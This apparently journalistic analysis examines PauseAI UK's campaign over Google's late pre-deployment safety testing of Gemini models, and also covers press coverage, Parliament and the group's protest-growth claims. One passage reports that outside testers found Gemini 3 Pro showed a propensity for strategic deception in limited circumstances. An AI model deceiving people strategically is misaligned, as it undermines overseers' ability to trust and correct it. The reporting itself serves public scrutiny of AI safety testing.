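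### A better story for the press

PauseAI UK gave the letter to TIME as an exclusive, and Fortune covered it the same day. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, circulated it on 1 September. The protest had produced one article in Business Insider and two in a local weekly.

The new coverage also stayed on topic. Both magazines explained what Google had promised, what it had published and when, and Nolan's article in Fortune listed all three demands. They hardly mentioned extinction, which had dominated the Islington Tribune's report. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, gave TIME the analogy of a car maker that released a vehicle and wanted feedback when the brakes failed. The analogy is a little unfair to Google, which says it had run its own tests, but it shows why the label "experimental" was a poor excuse.

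TIME got Google to admit that it had given UK AISI late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, after Fortune and the protesters had failed to get an answer. Google evidently found it harder to ignore a forthcoming story in a major magazine, backed by 60 politicians.

TIME also connected the letter to government policy. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time of the letter, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration. The letter was therefore partly a complaint that ministers had left the public relying on unenforceable promises from AI companies.

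A drawback of the narrow focus was that neither TIME nor Nolan told readers that PauseAI wants a pause. Readers could only have guessed this from the group's name.

Both outlets also wrongly dated the Seoul summit to February 2024. It took place on 21 and 22 May, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024*, so the error makes Google's promise look three months older than it was. The two outlets' sentences are so similar that Nolan probably took the date from TIME.

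### Did the letter change Google's behaviour?

Miller points out that Google gave UK AISI pre-deployment access to Gemini 3 Pro, its next major model, a couple of months after the letter. He is right about the access. Google released the model on 18 November 2025, the same day Semafor published *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*. In the launch announcement, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis and a colleague wrote that Google had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI". They wrote this on launch day, so the access must have begun before the release, but they did not say when it began or how long it lasted.

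Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) does not confirm this. It refers only to "third party evaluator(s)" and never mentions UK AISI.

The report is otherwise a clear improvement on the documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Stack's *Google releases Gemini 3, launches Antigravity platform* quoted from it on launch day, so Google had published its results on dangerous capabilities by then, rather than more than a month later as it had with 2.5 Pro. Google ran its full set of early-warning tests on the new model. It also wrote that outside testers' findings had informed its decision about whether the model had reached a critical level, so some outside testing came before the release. The testers had access to a similar earlier version, and Google judged that the final version was not materially more capable.

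Google also summarised the outsiders' findings, including unflattering ones. The outsiders reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts replied that this was unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was too poor at acting unnoticed.

It is much less clear that PauseAI UK caused any of this. Google had worked with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) long before the letter. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, December 2025) says that Google DeepMind had partnered with AISI since November 2023 "to test our most capable models". These tests may not all have come before release, but Google had given AISI limited pre-deployment access to at least one earlier Gemini model.

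Google may have been ahead of its competitors. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, four large developers agreed to allow testing before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given the institute that access. Google was probably the fourth, since it had earlier shared Gemini. The late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore looks like a lapse from a practice that Google resumed with early access to Gemini 3 Pro.

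Google also had a legal reason to improve its reports, which was a stronger incentive than the open letter. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", a term Google used in the Gemini 3 Pro report.

The letter may still have helped, because Google would not have wanted to admit to late access again with its next flagship. The most useful missing fact is when Google and UK AISI agreed on access to Gemini 3 Pro. If they agreed before August, the letter cannot have been the reason.

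### What became of the three demands

Google has come closer to meeting the demands in practice than in its promises.

The first demand was to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google DeepMind's public *Frontier safety* page did not define deployment as of July 2026. But although Google had argued in April 2025 that an experimental release did not need a safety report, it published one for Gemini 3 Pro, which it released as a "preview". In that report, Google also wrote that it runs early-warning tests for the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model.

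Google's older usage was looser. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which has funded PauseAI, recorded details of the outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The institute reports that the deepest access any outside tester had was to the 6 May preview version, with the safety filters off. One tester had continuous access for three to five weeks. The institute lists this as pre-deployment testing, although the public had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro since March. The label makes sense only if the March release did not count as deployment, or if every new version counts as a separate one.

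That page does not meet the second demand, for a timeline, because Google sets no deadline there for its safety reports. Publishing them on launch day is better than any timeline PauseAI was likely to get, but Google could stop without breaking a promise.

Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon in 2026 complicates both demands. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that Google first gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September. Google withheld it from the public for the time being, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (AFP, 2026). The safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), followed on 13 October. Under PauseAI's definition, a release to selected partners is not deployment, so a report could come out two weeks later and still be on time. But holding back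 a model for safety reasons is a bigger concession than anything PauseAI had demanded.

Google has partly met the third demand, which was to name each model's testers and say when they did their work. In the Gemini 3 announcement it named UK AISI, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, but added "and more". It gave no dates and did not match the testers to their findings, so readers cannot tell who found the deceptive behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, which makes outside testing a regular part of the report. Google's general policy is still to involve outsiders "where required or appropriate", which leaves it about as much discretion as the Seoul commitments did.

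None of the demands covers how a company interprets its results. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard hacking challenges in Google's older set, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It could not complete any of the 13 challenges in Google's harder set from start to finish, so Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level for cyberattacks. This may well be correct, but Google wrote the threshold, helped develop the tests and made the final judgement.

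### Small numbers in Parliament

PauseAI UK tried to build on the letter by working with MPs directly. In October 2025 it screened a documentary in Parliament about SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the state's governor had vetoed. Miller first wrote that the screening "helped to inform MPs and Peers" about what a British bill might contain. When Michaël Trazzi, who made the film, asked him how many of them had come, Miller said he believed it was two MPs, one peer and four or five parliamentary staff.

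The group was more successful in December, when it proposed and helped organise a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall. Westminster Hall is the Commons' second debating chamber, where MPs can raise a subject and hear a minister's reply but cannot change the law. PauseAI UK sent a memo to every MP beforehand and drafted some of the speeches.

Miller believes that three MPs, Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam, used the group's notes. This is hard for an outsider to check because Hansard, the official record of Parliament, covers what MPs said but not who drafted it. Lake and Mohamed had signed the August letter, which suggests that it helped PauseAI UK find sympathetic MPs, but Adam had not signed it. None of the three belongs to the governing party.

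PauseAI UK's relationship with Mohamed has been the most productive. He asked the group for suggestions when he had the chance to question ministers, and he tabled one of its proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential services from cyberattacks. Lake did not table the amendment the group offered him, but has stayed in touch.

One of the group's proposals for the bill is a way to tell UK AISI about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. The idea is modest and sensible, since it would let the institute compare its tests with what attackers actually do. In June 2026 PauseAI UK was still asking other MPs to co-sign Mohamed's amendment. An opposition MP can table an amendment alone, but it has little chance of passing unless the government supports it.

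By then, PauseAI UK had also started a campaign for an AI Liability Bill, which Miller considers the most useful law that Britain could realistically pass soon. Stronger liability would make developers legally responsible for harm done with their systems. Like the demands to Google, the bill is a much weaker measure than a pause.

### Are the protests doubling every seven months?

The next large protest outside DeepMind's office was a hunger strike that other activists, not PauseAI, held in September 2025, shortly after the letter came out.

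PauseAI UK's next big event was a march through King's Cross on 28 February 2026, past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. It organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group that focuses on the harm AI already does. Miller estimates that around 300 people came, while Pull the Plug estimated 500. The march received far more attention than the DeepMind protest, with coverage in MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal.

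Miller wrote in June 2026 that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had been doubling "approximately every 7 months", and called the growth "(very) roughly exponential". Attendance grew from 60 people at the DeepMind protest to 300 at the march eight months later. That is a factor of five, or about 2.3 doublings, so attendance doubled every 3.4 months between the two events.

But only about half the marchers came with PauseAI, and the count for June 2025 is also uncertain. The answer depends heavily on which figures one uses:

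| June 2025 | February 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 500 (Pull the Plug's estimate) | 2.6 months |
| 60 | 300 (Miller's estimate) | 3.4 months |
| 75 | 300 | 4 months |
| 60 | 150 (PauseAI's half) | 6 months |
| 75 | 150 | 8 months |

Seven months is therefore a conservative estimate for this period, and roughly accurate counting only PauseAI's half. But two protests are too few to establish a trend, and the protest before them drew only about 20 people.

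Trazzi questioned the growth claim in a comment on Miller's review, although he thinks highly of Miller and wants PauseAI UK to keep its funding. Miller conceded that the figure of 300 might exaggerate the trend because the march was a joint event. He added that 150 was probably too low, since many people had come for both groups and PauseAI had more sign-ups. He wrote that he had not meant seven months as a precise figure, only to show that the protests were growing at an accelerating rate.

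Miller said the February 2025 protest was small because he had put less work into it, which is a bigger problem for the claim. If attendance depends on effort, the numbers partly measure how much time PauseAI UK had, and it had much more after Miller began working on it nearly full-time. Such growth slows when the organisers run out of hours. Miller expects AI progress to bring in most new supporters, which would allow growth to continue, but it is impossible to tell the two causes apart from attendance figures alone.

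The difference matters because in one of Miller's two scenarios for success, a million people march after an AI disaster alarms the public. Starting from 300 people and doubling every seven months, PauseAI UK would reach a million only in late 2032. Trazzi calculated that the trend would produce a crowd of about 10,000 by early 2029, when some forecasters expect AI to outperform the best human experts. He estimated the probability of the whole scenario at roughly 0.5%, by multiplying a 50% chance that the doubling continues, a 10% chance of a suitable disaster and a 10% chance that the government responds.

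Miller replied that the last two are not independent, because a government is much more likely to respond to a huge march after a disaster. He also put the chance of a disaster at 30%. He is right that the two are linked, and this matters a great deal. With his 30%, and assuming an even chance of a response, the result is 7.5%, fifteen times Trazzi's figure. But these are guesses, and neither result accounts for Trazzi's further questions about whether such a march would happen without PauseAI and how much influence Britain would have over a treaty.

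Miller's other scenario requires 10,000 dedicated volunteers lobbying MPs. In June 2026 PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. Miller gave the group a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms society, or about 50% with ten staff, if five hours a month counts as dedicated.

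In June 2026, Miller planned to hold a conference in London within six months, followed by a protest at least twice the size of the February march. September's protest outside Downing Street reportedly came amid a surge of sign-ups to PauseAI, though the DeepMind protest had shown that sign-ups are a weaker measure than attendance. A rally on 21 November reportedly drew about 1,000 people, but this figure is less certain than the one for February. If it is right, the rally easily exceeded both Miller's target of 600 and the roughly 710 expected if attendance had doubled every seven months from a starting point of 300.
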